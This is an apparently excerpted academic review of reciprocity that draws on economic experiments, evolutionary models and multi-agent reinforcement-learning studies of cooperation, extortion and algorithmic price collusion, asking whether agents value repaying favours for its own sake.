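People who stop cooperating in the last round seem to have worked out how much future rounds are worth to them. Reuben and Suetens tested this in 2018 with a game in which the future was not worth cooperating for. At Northwestern University, 142 students played a prisoner's dilemma that had a 50% chance of being repeated once. As before, second movers chose in advance how to reply in each round.

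A player who defected against a cooperator earned 50 points and left the other with 9. Mutual defection earned 25 each, while mutual cooperation earned 37 in one version and 30 in another. Suppose the first mover cooperates, and will cooperate again only if the second mover does. This is the most favourable case for building a reputation. In the 37-point version, the expected totals are:

| Second mover's strategy | Her payoff | First mover's payoff |
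|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 62.5 | 21.5 |
| Reciprocate, then defect | 62 | 41.5 |
| Always reciprocate | 55.5 | 55.5 |

Reciprocating and then defecting loses half a point even here, and 7.5 points in the 30-point version. A second mover who wants only money should therefore always defect, whatever she believes about her partner.

Most did, but after at least ten earlier games, 19% still chose to reciprocate and then defect in the 37-point version, as did 6% in the 30-point version. Random error is an unlikely explanation, because only 3% chose to defect first and reciprocate in the second period, even though this would have earned more against the actual first movers.

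Some students may have planned to reciprocate out of a habit of staying on good terms with people they might meet again. They had little opportunity to unlearn this habit during the experiment. By the later games, first movers cooperated only 9% of the time in the 37-point version, so second movers who planned to reciprocate rarely had to do so. However, a fixed habit would not explain why the strategy was so much less common in the 30-point version.

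The other explanation Reuben and Suetens consider is a weak concern for others. They model this as a dislike of earning more than one's partner, but using the weight λ gives a similar result. In the table, a player who reciprocates and then defects gives up half a point to leave her partner 20 points better off. That is worthwhile if λ exceeds 0.025, and always reciprocating is better still only if λ exceeds 0.46. A player whose λ is between these values will cooperate first and defect in the last round, as a selfish reputation builder would in other games.

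In the 30-point version, the two limits rise to 0.58 and 0.95. The higher limits could explain why fewer people reciprocated and then defected, but they also predict that fewer people would always reciprocate, and that share was 14% in both versions. With about 35 second movers in each version, 14% is only five people, so the experiment could have missed a fair-sized difference. People who always reciprocate may also be following a norm that does not depend much on how much they give up by reciprocating.

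The weak-concern explanation also makes the 2012 result harder to interpret. The continuation probability was so close to the selfish threshold that a λ of just over 0.02 would have made cooperation worthwhile against a partner using grim trigger. Some of the 33% who built reputations may have been selfish players who expected to meet reciprocators, while others may have cared slightly about their partner or followed a habit.

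Reuben and Suetens suggest testing for habit by changing the chance of a second period while adjusting the payoffs so that reciprocating and then defecting always loses the same amount. If people used this strategy more when another meeting was more likely, the prospect of meeting again would be influencing them for some reason other than money.

### Gratitude and obligation

In *Gratitude as Moral Sentiment* (2010), David DeSteno and colleagues tried to produce gratitude by staging a computer problem and having someone who secretly worked for them help the participant solve it. The participant then played a game in which money was worth more to the other player than to its owner. People who had been helped gave more than those who had not, and reported gratitude statistically accounted for the difference.

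They gave more even when the other player was a stranger who, like Carol in the earlier test, had done nothing for them. The extra giving therefore doesn't fit a strict definition of terminal reciprocity, although a particular person's kindness had prompted the gratitude behind it. Gratitude may work partly by making people more generous in general for a while.

People can also repay because they feel obliged to. In *The psychological, computational, and neural foundations of indebtedness*, Xiaoxue Gao and colleagues (2024) paired participants with a partner who could spend money to reduce their pain. The researchers varied whether participants thought the partner knew they could repay him. When participants thought he knew, they were more likely to see his help as strategic and felt more obligation. When they thought he didn't know, they felt more gratitude and more guilt about what the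 help had cost him.

Obligation and guilt both motivated people to repay favours, so a favour that looks self-interested can still be repaid. But grateful people would probably behave differently from obliged people if they could avoid the giver, as some students chose to do in Malmendier and colleagues' sharing experiment.

### Why the estimates differ

The table compares how often people repaid cooperation or trust when they knew the meeting was their last. The price is how much a person gave up for each unit the partner gained.

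| Experiment | Price | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Reuben and Suetens, 2012 | 0.92 | 21% |
| Reuben and Suetens, 2018, 30-point version | 0.95 | 19% |
| Reuben and Suetens, 2018, 37-point version | 0.46 | 19% |
| Johnsen and Kvaløy, second meeting announced | 1.00 | 34% |
| Johnsen and Kvaløy, second meeting a surprise | 1.00 | 62% |

Price alone does not explain the differences. In the 2018 experiment, the share stayed at 19% when the price was halved, and people repaid most often in the trust game, where the price was highest.

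A more important difference is what counts as repayment. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the second mover had to share the gains equally or leave her partner with the worst payoff in the game. In the trust game, she could return any amount. If the first mover sent 60, the second mover received 180, and returning 61 counted as repayment even though she kept 119. Many people who would repay something may be unwilling to share the gains equally.

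The trust game also shows a weakness of λ as a measure. Each unit returned costs the responder 1 and gives the sender 1, so a responder with a fixed λ would return nothing if it were below 1 and everything if it were above 1. In the second meeting, trusted responders returned on average about 30% of what they received when both meetings were announced and about 40% when the second was a surprise. Either their concern for the sender weakened as they returned more, or they had some idea of a fair share. Without a control such as Cox's, where the experimenter creates the same unequal sums, some of this money could also have come from plain generosity or a dislike of being richer than the sender.

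The percentages also describe different groups. Reuben and Suetens asked every second mover what she would do if the first mover cooperated, while Johnsen and Kvaløy could observe repayment only from responders whom a sender had trusted. After a surprise, senders were better at choosing whom to trust, which raises the 62% without making any responder more reciprocal.

These experiments do little to distinguish people who valued repaying from people who repaid out of habit, because none of them made repayment worthless to the recipient, the way the hail did in the example of Alan's corn.

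## Why might payoff-driven selection produce agents that value reciprocity itself?

Natural selection spreads traits whose carriers leave more offspring, but the carriers need not want the effect that makes a trait spread. People like sweet food because sugar fed their ancestors, yet someone who orders a diet cola wants the sweetness and gets almost no calories. In the same way, selection could leave people with a wish to repay favours for its own sake, even though someone who repays in a known last round ends up poorer than someone who keeps the benefit.

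In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, Trivers (1971) modelled how selection can favour helping others who later help in return, and how it can work against cheats. He argued that gratitude, friendship, sympathy, trust, suspicion, guilt, moral anger, and some forms of dishonesty and hypocrisy are adaptations that regulate these exchanges. He also thought that everyone has both altruistic and cheating tendencies.

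Suppose Alan's help raises λ, the weight Beth puts on his payoff, to 0.5. She repays him because she now cares how his harvest turns out, and he keeps helping her. She never has to estimate δ. If her ancestors nearly always met their helpers again, this feeling would have earned them more than it lost them in the occasional last round. Biologists distinguish the ultimate cause of a behaviour, the reason it spread, from its proximate cause, the mechanism that produces it in the individual. Beth's motive can be terminal even though gratitude spread because of its benefits. Reinforcement learning raises a similar question about whether an agent comes to pursue the reward that shaped it.

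Beth's ancestors could also have benefited from a habit of returning favours or a talent for calculation. Any explanation of terminal reciprocity has to account for why selection produced agents that value reciprocity itself, rather than just one of those traits.

### A visible willingness to repay

One weakness of calculation is that other people can predict it. If Alan knows that Beth is selfish, he won't help her at the last harvest in the hope that she'll return the favor. He also has no reason to fear retaliation if forgiving him would leave her better off.

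Robert Frank proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions solve this problem by committing people to act against their immediate interests. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, guilt can stop a person from cheating even when cheating would benefit her, and anger can make her punish a cheat even if doing so harms her. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* notes that Frank began the book with the Hatfields' massacre of McCoys. The killings were self-defeating, but a family that everyone expects to take revenge may suffer fewer wrongs.

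Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari formalized this kind of argument in *Explaining Reciprocal Behavior in Simple Strategic Games* (1992), using the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, people do whatever best satisfies their preferences, but their number of offspring depends only on their material payoffs.

A taste for repaying can spread when others can recognize it, as a single exchange with the farmers' numbers shows. Alan decides whether to help Beth, and she then decides whether to repay him. A reciprocator repays and an opportunist does not. If Alan can tell which Beth is, he helps her only if she is a reciprocator. Reciprocators therefore get 2 and opportunists get 0, so reciprocators leave more offspring, even though each could have had 3 by not repaying once Alan had helped.

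If Alan can't tell reciprocators from opportunists, a reciprocator he helps still gets 2 but an opportunist gets 3, so opportunists spread. Once reciprocators make up less than a third of the population, Alan loses more than he gains on average by helping a random person, so he stops. Both types then get 0, so selection doesn't bring the reciprocators back.

Reciprocators can outperform opportunists even if dispositions are only partly visible. Suppose Alan recognises an opportunist with probability q and helps everyone else. An opportunist averages 3(1 − q), so reciprocators do better if q is above 1/3, the same c/b threshold as for reputations among villagers. Reciprocators must also be fairly common to begin with. At q = 1/2, Alan gains from helping people he hasn't identified as opportunists only if more than a fifth of the population are reciprocators.

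Faking undermines this argument. An opportunist who can pass as a reciprocator gets 3 minus whatever she loses by faking, so she does better than a real reciprocator unless that loss is more than 1. The argument therefore needs signals that are difficult to imitate or that greatly reduce an imitator's payoff. A sincere smile may be one, since most people find it hard to produce at will, but a cheat can still benefit if she convinces others often enough.

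Other models support a weaker version of Frank's claim. *On the evolutionary stability of preferences for reciprocity* (2000) found that reciprocators can persist alongside opportunists under a variety of conditions. But selfish agents can also lose to agents who maximise the pair's total payoff rather than reciprocate. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), selfish agents may get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium, though neither type is sure to prevail in every game.

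Of the explanations considered here, commitment best supports a terminal value. If Beth would repay help only for future gain, Alan could see her motive and still have no assurance that she would repay him at the last harvest. But if people only ever exchanged help with the harvest, a visible habit of repaying might reassure him as well as a terminal value would.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* suggests why selection might produce more than habit. When complicated strategies reduce an agent's payoff, selection in a single game favours a simple fixed action. Across many games, keeping a separate setting for each context can reduce the payoff so much that selection instead favours agents who maximise a subjective utility. For example, Beth might have to repay Alan with a day's work, the loan of a cart or a warning about thieves. A general concern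 for people who have helped her could guide her in all three cases, while a habit formed in the fields would not.

Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, also found that a strong preference for reciprocation evolves when agents randomly face either an ultimatum game or a dictator game and cannot change their social preferences to suit the game. But indirect evolutionary models often restrict the strategies available to agents, and dropping the restriction can undermine their results, according to the paper on complexity costs.

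### Mistaking a long relationship for a single meeting

Even if nobody can see Beth's disposition, selection might favour helping because she can't be sure whether she will meet Alan again. Suppose he uses tit-for-tat, and that repeated relationships last five rounds on average. Her expected totals are:

| | They meet once | They meet repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Beth uses tit-for-tat | 2 | 10 |
| Beth always defects | 3 | 3 |
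| Loss from choosing wrongly | 1 | 7 |

Helping Alan lowers Beth's payoff by 1 today but brings her 2 in each of four further rounds if the relationship continues. She therefore loses 1 if she mistakes a single meeting for the start of a relationship, and 7 if she makes the opposite mistake. Helping is worthwhile if the chance of meeting again is above 1/8, so at 15% Beth should help Alan even though she will probably never see him again.

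Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, simulated how errors about whether an encounter is one-shot or repeated would shape a population of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. In each generation, the program paired the agents at random and made each pair's encounter one-shot or repeated. Each agent saw an unreliable cue about which kind of encounter it was in, calculated the odds correctly, and believed the more likely answer. It then used either tit-for-tat or permanent defection, and its payoff affected how many offspring it left.

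Agents inherited two probabilities of cooperating, with occasional mutations. One applied when an agent concluded that the encounter would repeat, and the other when it concluded that the encounter would not. In the first generation, these were close to 1 and 0 respectively. If the standard advice to defect in one-shot games were right for these agents, the second probability should have stayed near 0.

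It rose substantially. The table gives results for b = 3, c = 1 and an even mix of one-shot and repeated encounters. The third column shows the result of the calculation above, assuming a cooperative partner.

| Average length of a repeated encounter | Chance that a one-shot belief is wrong | Chance needed to make helping worthwhile | Cooperation after a one-shot belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 16% | 12.5% | 87% |
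| 10 rounds | 16% | 5.6% | 96% |
| 10 rounds | 7% | 5.6% | 47% |

Delton and colleagues also simulated agents that always acted on their beliefs but could evolve how much evidence they needed to believe that an encounter would repeat. With the same payoffs, these agents came to cooperate in about 60% of one-shot encounters and to defect in only 1% of repeated ones. The main pattern held when agents sometimes defected by accident and used grim trigger, a strategy that makes such accidents more damaging.

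The agents are less irrational than their beliefs suggest, because "one-shot" here means only that a single meeting is more likely than not. A selfish agent who took account of the 16% chance of meeting again, instead of treating it as zero, would help too. Even the clearest cues in the simulations left a 7% chance of error. Cues twice as distinct would reduce that to about 0.14%, and helping would then be worthwhile only if repeated encounters averaged more than about 370 rounds. Neighbours who deal with each other daily reach that number in about a year, but many other relationships never would.

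The result also depends on how other people behave. With a 16% chance of meeting again and five-round relationships, helping is worthwhile only if about four fifths of partners in repeated encounters cooperate. In the first generation, roughly 84% did, just above that threshold. Among people who usually defect, misjudging whether she would meet someone again would barely reduce Beth's payoff, and she would have no reason to start helping.

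In the first set of simulations, selection changes an agent's probability of cooperating, and nothing in the agent represents its partner's welfare. This resembles a cached habit more than a terminal value. Delton and colleagues suggest that selection could have implemented the same policy in humans through motives that cause generosity even without apparent gain. That is possible, but the simulations can't distinguish such a motive from a rule that makes people help. They also concern initial generosity more than repayment, since in a one-shot encounter neither player has yet received anything from the other.

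### When thinking costs too much

Delton and colleagues' agents could calculate the odds without losing any payoff, but agents in Bear and Rand's *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (2016) lose some payoff when they deliberate about which kind of game they are in. An agent can use a fast intuitive response, which is the same in every game, or deliberate and choose differently in one-shot and reciprocal games. The amount lost by deliberating varies from one encounter to the next.

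Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, restate the model with p as the probability that an encounter has future consequences. In those encounters, both players get 0 if only one cooperates, so cooperating with a cooperator is best for oneself. The remaining encounters are ordinary one-shot dilemmas. Against someone who cooperates intuitively, intuitive cooperation gains an additional b − c with probability p and loses c otherwise. It is therefore worthwhile if p(b − c) > (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p > c/b.

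Two strategies can be equilibria. An intuitive defector never deliberates and always defects. A dual-process cooperator helps by default but sometimes deliberates, and defects if she finds that the game is one-shot. Deliberating saves her the cost of helping, c, in the fraction 1 − p of encounters that are one-shot, so she does it only when it costs less than c(1 − p). *Thinking Fast and Slow on Networks* (2018) found that selection also favours one or the other of these strategies when agents interact only with their neighbours.

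Suppose c is 1 and the cost of thinking is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. At p = 0.6, a dual-process cooperator thinks 40% of the time, so she helps in 60% of one-shot games. At p = 0.9, she thinks only 10% of the time and helps in 90% of one-shot games, because cooperation benefits her more often and she has less reason to check whether it does.

If deliberation can go wrong, an agent may stop deliberating altogether. Suppose cooperation gives the partner four times what the cooperator gives up (b = 4), and the agent has a 10% chance of misjudging the game. Under Bear and colleagues' formula, deliberation then has a negative expected value once the probability that the game is repeated (p) exceeds 0.75. Above that threshold, the risk of accidentally losing a useful partner outweighs the benefit of refusing a useless one, as in Delton and colleagues' simulations.

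A dual-process cooperator is kind out of cached habit. She wants only her own payoff and stops being kind when she works out that kindness will not benefit her, whereas a terminal reciprocator would still repay Alan after thinking it over. The model predicts that people who rely on intuition cooperate more in one-shot games, and Bear and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that supports this. But Isler and colleagues found small effects, which suggests that fast habits explain only part of one-shot cooperation.

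The model's prediction about which impulse people start with is also fragile. In Bear and Rand's version, selection never favours agents who intuitively defect but sometimes deliberate in order to cooperate. Such an agent, who defects until she has worked out that cooperation will benefit her, is close to a pure case of instrumental reciprocity. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) challenges Bear and Rand's conclusion. An early version, described in Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam* (2016), replaced the even spread of thinking costs with more general distributions, including hump-shaped ones.

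Conditional behaviour can reduce an agent's payoff even without conscious thought. In *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026), strong reciprocators can coexist with defectors, but their stable share falls as they lose more payoff by carrying out their conditional rule. Harsher punishment of defectors increases that share.

### Adaptation or misfire?

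Researchers disagree about whether generosity in one-shot encounters is an adaptation. It may instead be a by-product of adaptation to repeated encounters. Human ancestors lived in small groups and dealt with the same people for decades, so a generous disposition that served them well might lead people to make useless sacrifices in anonymous laboratory experiments.

Others think selection favoured strong reciprocity itself. *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* lists explanations based on cultural evolution and on group selection during events that threaten extinction. When a group is close to collapse, its members have little future to protect, so self-interested cooperation may fail just when the group needs it. A group whose members cooperate anyway could be more likely to survive. Selection would then favour people who are willing to cooperate at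 a loss, even if they know exactly how short the future is.

The misfire view is weakened by evidence that people know when a game won't continue. Experimenters tell subjects when a game is one-shot, and most subjects say they believe it. Second movers in Reuben and Suetens's experiment returned cooperation much less often in the last round, so people also notice when a relationship is ending.

Delton and colleagues reply that people's stated beliefs may differ from the assessments that guide their behaviour. They cite evidence that people often stay as generous when they are told they are anonymous, but become less generous when the procedure makes their anonymity obvious. But people who simply dislike looking selfish would behave the same way.

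Their position falls between the two views. They call one-shot generosity a necessary by-product of selection for reciprocity under uncertainty. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of tipping at a restaurant abroad that you never plan to revisit. The tip may bring you nothing, but if people are sometimes wrong about which places they will revisit, a disposition to tip could still be well adapted despite losses like this one.

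This defence explains generosity only where people who meet repeatedly already tend to cooperate. Since mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, something else has to explain why ancestral groups cooperated enough for the defence to apply. Cultural norms or competition between groups might explain this, so the rival accounts could each explain part of the same behaviour.

One-shot generosity can come from a terminal value even if it is a misfire. The diet cola drinker really does like sweetness, and Beth may really want to repay Alan, even if she has that desire because gratitude once benefited her ancestors. Nor does a well-adapted disposition have to involve a terminal value, since it might be only a habit. We can learn more about Beth's motive from whether she would still go to Alan's field after hail has ruined his crop than from whether her ancestors profited from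 going.

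## What do reinforcement learners acquire when rewarded only for their own payoff?

We can't check what repaying favours earned our ancestors, but a computer program's history is easier to know because a programmer chooses its reward. In the simplest case, called an own-payoff reward, the program is rewarded only for its own score in the game. Such a program can still learn to return help. It may do so because returning help protects its future score, because training has left it with a habit, or because it never learned that it could score higher by refusing.

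### How reward changes a policy

A reinforcement learner starts with a more or less arbitrary policy. It acts, receives a reward, and adjusts the policy so that actions with better results become more likely. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps a table with an estimate for each action in each situation. The estimate is the total reward the learner expects if it takes that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After each round, the learner moves the estimate a small step towards

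reward just received + δ × best estimate for the situation it is now in

Here δ is the learner's discount factor. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by choosing at random, so that it also learns about the alternatives.

Suppose a Q-learner plays the donation game against tit-for-tat, with the farmers' payoffs and a δ of 0.8. Its estimates all start at 0, and each step covers a tenth of the distance. When its partner helps, helping brings 2 and raises the estimate for helping to 0.2. Refusing brings 3 and raises that estimate to 0.3, so at first refusing looks better. But tit-for-tat answers each refusal with a refusal, and the learner gradually finds that rounds after its own refusals are worth less. This lowers what it expects from refusing. With enough exploration, the estimates settle at these values:

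| | Partner is about to help | Partner is about to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learner helps | 10 | 7 |
| Learner refuses | 8.6 | 5.6 |

The learner therefore helps in both situations. All four numbers are estimates of its own score, and none of them includes the partner's payoff.

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested a variety of Q-learners in this game. Some used tables, and others used recurrent neural networks, which can in theory retain information from any earlier round. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. They had much more trouble against another Q-learner, although tables, longer histories and longer periods of exploration helped.

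Whether a learner stops helping at the end of a game depends on what it can observe. Suppose it plays tit-for-tat for exactly 100 rounds, future rewards count in full, and it sees the round number. Nothing follows round 100, so its payoff estimates for that round settle at 3 for refusing and 2 for helping, and it refuses. In round 99, it helps, because helping earns 2 and then 3 in round 100, while refusing would earn 3 and then 0. The learner ends up building a reputation by helping for 99 rounds, then refuses in the last, for a total payoff of 201.

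A learner that can't tell which round it is in has to use the same estimates in every round. It can't refuse in round 100 without also refusing earlier, so it does best by helping every time, for a total payoff of 200. An observer can't tell from its help in the last round what it values.

### When the partner is learning too

Tit-for-tat rewards help from the first round. A partner that is itself just starting to learn usually doesn't, as a formula from Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, makes clear. Suppose the partner helps with probability p after the learner has helped and with probability q after the learner has refused. The difference, r = p − q, is the partner's degree of reciprocity. Each additional act of help costs the learner c and brings it r more acts of help on average, so helping more often raises its long-run payoff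 only if

rb > c

For the farmers, r has to exceed 1/3. A partner who helps 60% of the time after help and 40% after a refusal has an r of 0.2, so a learner who gives up 1 gets back only 0.6. An untrained partner acts more or less at random, with an r near 0, so the learner gives up 1 and gets almost nothing back. Two untrained learners therefore push each other towards refusing. By the time one of them starts returning help by chance, the other may have stopped helping. Each learner's estimates are also out of date, because its partner has changed since the learner formed them.

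Pairs of learners rewarded only for their own payoff often defect, but not always. Dolgopolov's *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that, for a wide class of algorithms, learning always ends in one of two states, and that the learning rate and the payoffs determine whether the players cooperate or defect. Meylahn's *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games* (2021) finds three pairs of policies that Q-learners with a one-round memory never leave once they reach them, and shows that endless cycles are also possible at some discount factors. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) shows that learners can move from always defecting to win-stay lose-shift if their starting estimates are optimistic enough. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) uses a critical value that depends on the discount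 factor to predict where cooperation gives way to defection.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, learners can remain at mutual grim trigger or mutual win-stay lose-shift above the same values of δ that selfish players who calculated everything would need. For the farmers, these values are 1/3 for grim trigger and 1/2 for win-stay lose-shift. In simulations, agents reliably learned win-stay lose-shift. Grim trigger becomes unstable when δ is high and agents rarely explore. Learners estimate payoffs from limited samples of play, and chance errors in these estimates can move a pair out of mutual defection. Smaller samples make this more likely.

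Wolfe and Plotkin simulated a population of 2,500 agents all learning at once. Each agent adjusted p and q in whatever direction most increased its own average payoff against everybody else, in a game where the helper gave up half as much as the recipient gained. When all agents adjusted at the same rate, the population ended in permanent defection. When some adjusted up to 39 times as fast as others, it ended at generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns help and still helps after about half of all refusals.

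At first, both populations became unforgiving because average reciprocity was close to zero and helpers got back less than they gave up. Slow learners changed less during this phase, so more of them still reliably returned help when it ended, which made helping profitable again.

The agents end up forgiving as often as generous tit-for-tat because at that rate they gain nothing by helping more or less. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, which leaves r at exactly c/b, so an extra act of help returns just what the helper gave up. With the farmers' payoffs, agents would forgive two thirds of refusals. They reach this rate by following their own payoffs one small step at a time, though an observer might take it for kindness.

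### Taking the partner's learning into account

An ordinary learner adjusts its policy as though its partner's policy were fixed. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method, known as LOLA, that drops this assumption. Let J₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected payoff when the two agents' policies have settings θ₁ and θ₂. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase J₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to increase

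J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(θ₁))

where Δθ₂ is the step an ordinary learner in the partner's place would take next. That step depends on how agent 1 behaves. By Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, the partner's next step is towards helping if agent 1's reciprocity is above c/b, and towards refusing if it is below. Agent 1 is better off when its partner helps more, so it now has a reason to become reciprocal, even though its own payoff is still all that counts. LOLA agents whose policy is a simple table of probabilities learn something close to tit-for-tat.

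Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that this result depends on how the program stores its policy. LOLA can turn two neural networks that behave identically but have different weights into networks that behave quite differently. With neural networks, LOLA often ended in permanent defection. Their proximal version, POLA, penalises each update for how much it changes the agent's behaviour rather than its weights. In its ideal form, POLA makes equivalent updates to policies that behave the same way, and the practical versions come close.

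Zhao and colleagues tested POLA in prisoner's dilemmas and in the coin game, where a red and a blue agent move around a nine-square grid. An agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is its colour. Agents cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. POLA agents learned to do this much more reliably than LOLA agents, which soon took every coin they could reach.

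POLA agents defected against a program that always defected, so they had not become unconditional cooperators. This doesn't show whether they were selfish or terminal reciprocators, because either would refuse to help such a partner. Zhao and colleagues also used a fairly loose standard for tit-for-tat in their simplest game, where an agent could qualify while still helping after up to 65% of refusals. At the payoffs in their full-history game, a selfish partner would benefit from helping only if the agent's r were at least about 0.5. An agent that always returned help and also helped after 64% of refusals would have an r of only 0.36. However, Zhao and colleagues publish the detailed probabilities and report that these support the same conclusion.

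LOLA calculates the partner's next learning step. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) instead let agents learn from experience how their actions affect a partner's learning. An agent plays a long series of games while its partner updates its policy between them. The training method credits each action with rewards in the current game and all later ones, including any gain from having changed the partner's policy. A partner normally learns from many games at once, so one action changes its policy very little, and the method adds up these small effects.

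These agents learned extortion when they faced ordinary learners. Suppose an agent helps half the time after its partner helps, and never after a refusal. Its r is 0.5, above the farmers' threshold of 1/3, so a selfish partner does best by always helping. The partner then averages 0.5 a round and the extortionist 2.5. Two patient farmers could sustain the same unequal arrangement.

When two extortionists meet, each helps only half as often as the other, so help soon dies out and both get 0. But each faces a partner with an r of 0.5, so each would gain by helping more, and learning moves both towards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues observed the same change when they trained extortionate agents against each other in a group that included some ordinary learners. Without those learners, the learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other, because they had no chance to learn that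 their conduct could influence anyone.

The same account explains why LOLA agents cooperate when they look a few steps ahead in their partner's learning, but try to extort each other when they look 20 steps ahead, so that both earn little. When Meulemans and colleagues trained an ordinary learner against one of these 20-step policies, the learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms.

Learning-aware agents were also trained in a richer game, CleanUp-lite, in which two players collect apples that grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Either player can clean the river, which takes time away from collecting apples, or "zap" the other to immobilise it for a while. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly with each other and zapped less than agents trained by other methods. When paired with ordinary learners, they left most of the cleaning to those learners.

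In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without any special treatment of the partner's learning. Their agents played half their games against another learner and half against fixed policies chosen at random. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves and adapt within a single 100-round game. This is in-context learning, in which behaviour changes while the network's weights stay the same.

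An agent that adapts this quickly can be extorted. Weis and colleagues froze one such agent and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two extortionists then trained together, they became cooperative, as before. Agents that learned all of this in one mixed group also ended up cooperating, but they defected if they could see from the start who their partner was, or if they had trained only against another learner.

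### Two explanations for high prices

Sellers face a similar problem to the farmers. Two shops both profit from high prices, but either can gain customers by undercutting the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues had Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. Each program was rewarded for its own profit and could observe the previous period's prices. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price.

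The researchers forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period, because a record of high prices would not show why they stayed high. They then let both programs follow their learned policies again. The rival also cut its price, and both gradually returned to the high prices over the following periods. The temporary price war generally made the original cut unprofitable.

This is good evidence that the programs' policies contained a deterrent. It would be stronger with a control in which the researchers force a program to raise its price. If the rival responded with the same price war, it would be reacting to anything unfamiliar rather than punishing a cut.

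Later work showed that high prices can arise without any deterrent. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024), John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied programs that gave no weight to future profits and so had nothing to gain from collusion. Prices could still end up near the monopoly level when each program learned only from the price it had charged, but they became competitive when each program also calculated what it would have earned at other prices. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin likewise argued in 2023 that apparent collusion can come from too little exploration rather than sophisticated strategy.

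*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* shows how such a failure can occur in a single-round donation game, where agents remember nothing and refusing is always better. Suppose two learners mostly help. Now and then one refuses at random and gets 3, so refusing starts to look better. Once both switch to refusing, they get 0 and their estimates for refusing quickly fall. They rarely try helping, so their estimates for helping stay high, and both go back to it. Learners with sufficiently optimistic starting estimates can stay in this pattern as long as the share of moves they choose at random is below 1 − √(c/b), or 42% with the farmers' payoffs, and they cooperate more as that share falls.

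Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accepted in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023) that programs sometimes settle on high prices even where collusion is impossible, and that the amount and kind of exploration matter. The dispute is now mostly about which explanation fits a particular program. Forcing a price cut can help to decide this, because programs without memory cannot retaliate.

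Terminal reciprocity is hard to identify in learned agents. An agent that keeps helping when it has nothing to gain may value helping, or it may have tried refusing too rarely to learn how much reward refusing brings.

### Testing what a trained policy responds to

Behaviour in a known last round is the most obvious test of motive, but most of these agents could not be tested this way. A policy with a one-round memory consists of five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, so it cannot represent that the game is about to end. Weis and colleagues' agents read the whole history and could in principle count the rounds, but they chose 100 rounds because that was long enough for their small networks to play as if the game were endless.

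Even an agent that can see which round it is in may not learn to refuse in the last one. Against tit-for-tat, refusing in round 100 raises the total from 200 to 201, a gain of half a percent that the agent could easily fail to learn. In a five-round game, the same refusal raises the total from 10 to 11, a gain of 10 percent. An experimenter could therefore use short games of varying length, announce the length at the start, and check that the announcement changes the agent's behaviour in some way before drawing any conclusion from the last round.

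Meulemans and colleagues report the closest thing to a last-round result. Their learning-aware agents played a fixed number of games in a row against ordinary learners. Early in the series, the agents rarely defected and encouraged their partners to cooperate. Towards the end, they exploited that cooperation. This looks like reputation building, and it shows that a network can learn to respond to an approaching end when there is enough to gain. It is less clear whether learning-aware agents do the same to each other, because the main result for those pairs is an average over the whole series, which could hide a brief defection at the end.

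There is better evidence on how agents treat exploitable partners. Weis and colleagues trained agents against random fixed policies and then tested them on particular ones. The agents quickly found the best reply to each, and the best reply to a partner who helps regardless is to refuse to help in return. Meulemans and colleagues' agents exploited ordinary learners but cooperated with agents like themselves, without being told which was which. Terminal reciprocators would have helped both kinds of partner in return, at least if they regarded an ordinary learner's help as kind. But training had rewarded these agents for exploiting such partners, so their behavior isn't surprising. It would be more interesting to test an agent that had never met an exploitable partner during training.

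Researchers have often varied the discount factor, and cooperation generally needs a high one, but they usually train new agents at each value. This shows that own-payoff training produces cooperation when cooperation is profitable, but not what an agent that already cooperates would do if its future became shorter.

| Test | Closest experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observable horizon | Meulemans and colleagues' fixed series of games | Agents exploit ordinary learners towards the end |
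| Changed discount factor | Several, with new training at each value | Cooperation depends on a high enough value |
| Exploitable partner | Weis and colleagues; Meulemans and colleagues | Agents exploit the partner |
| Altered payoffs without retraining | Not part of these groups' main experiments | Unknown |

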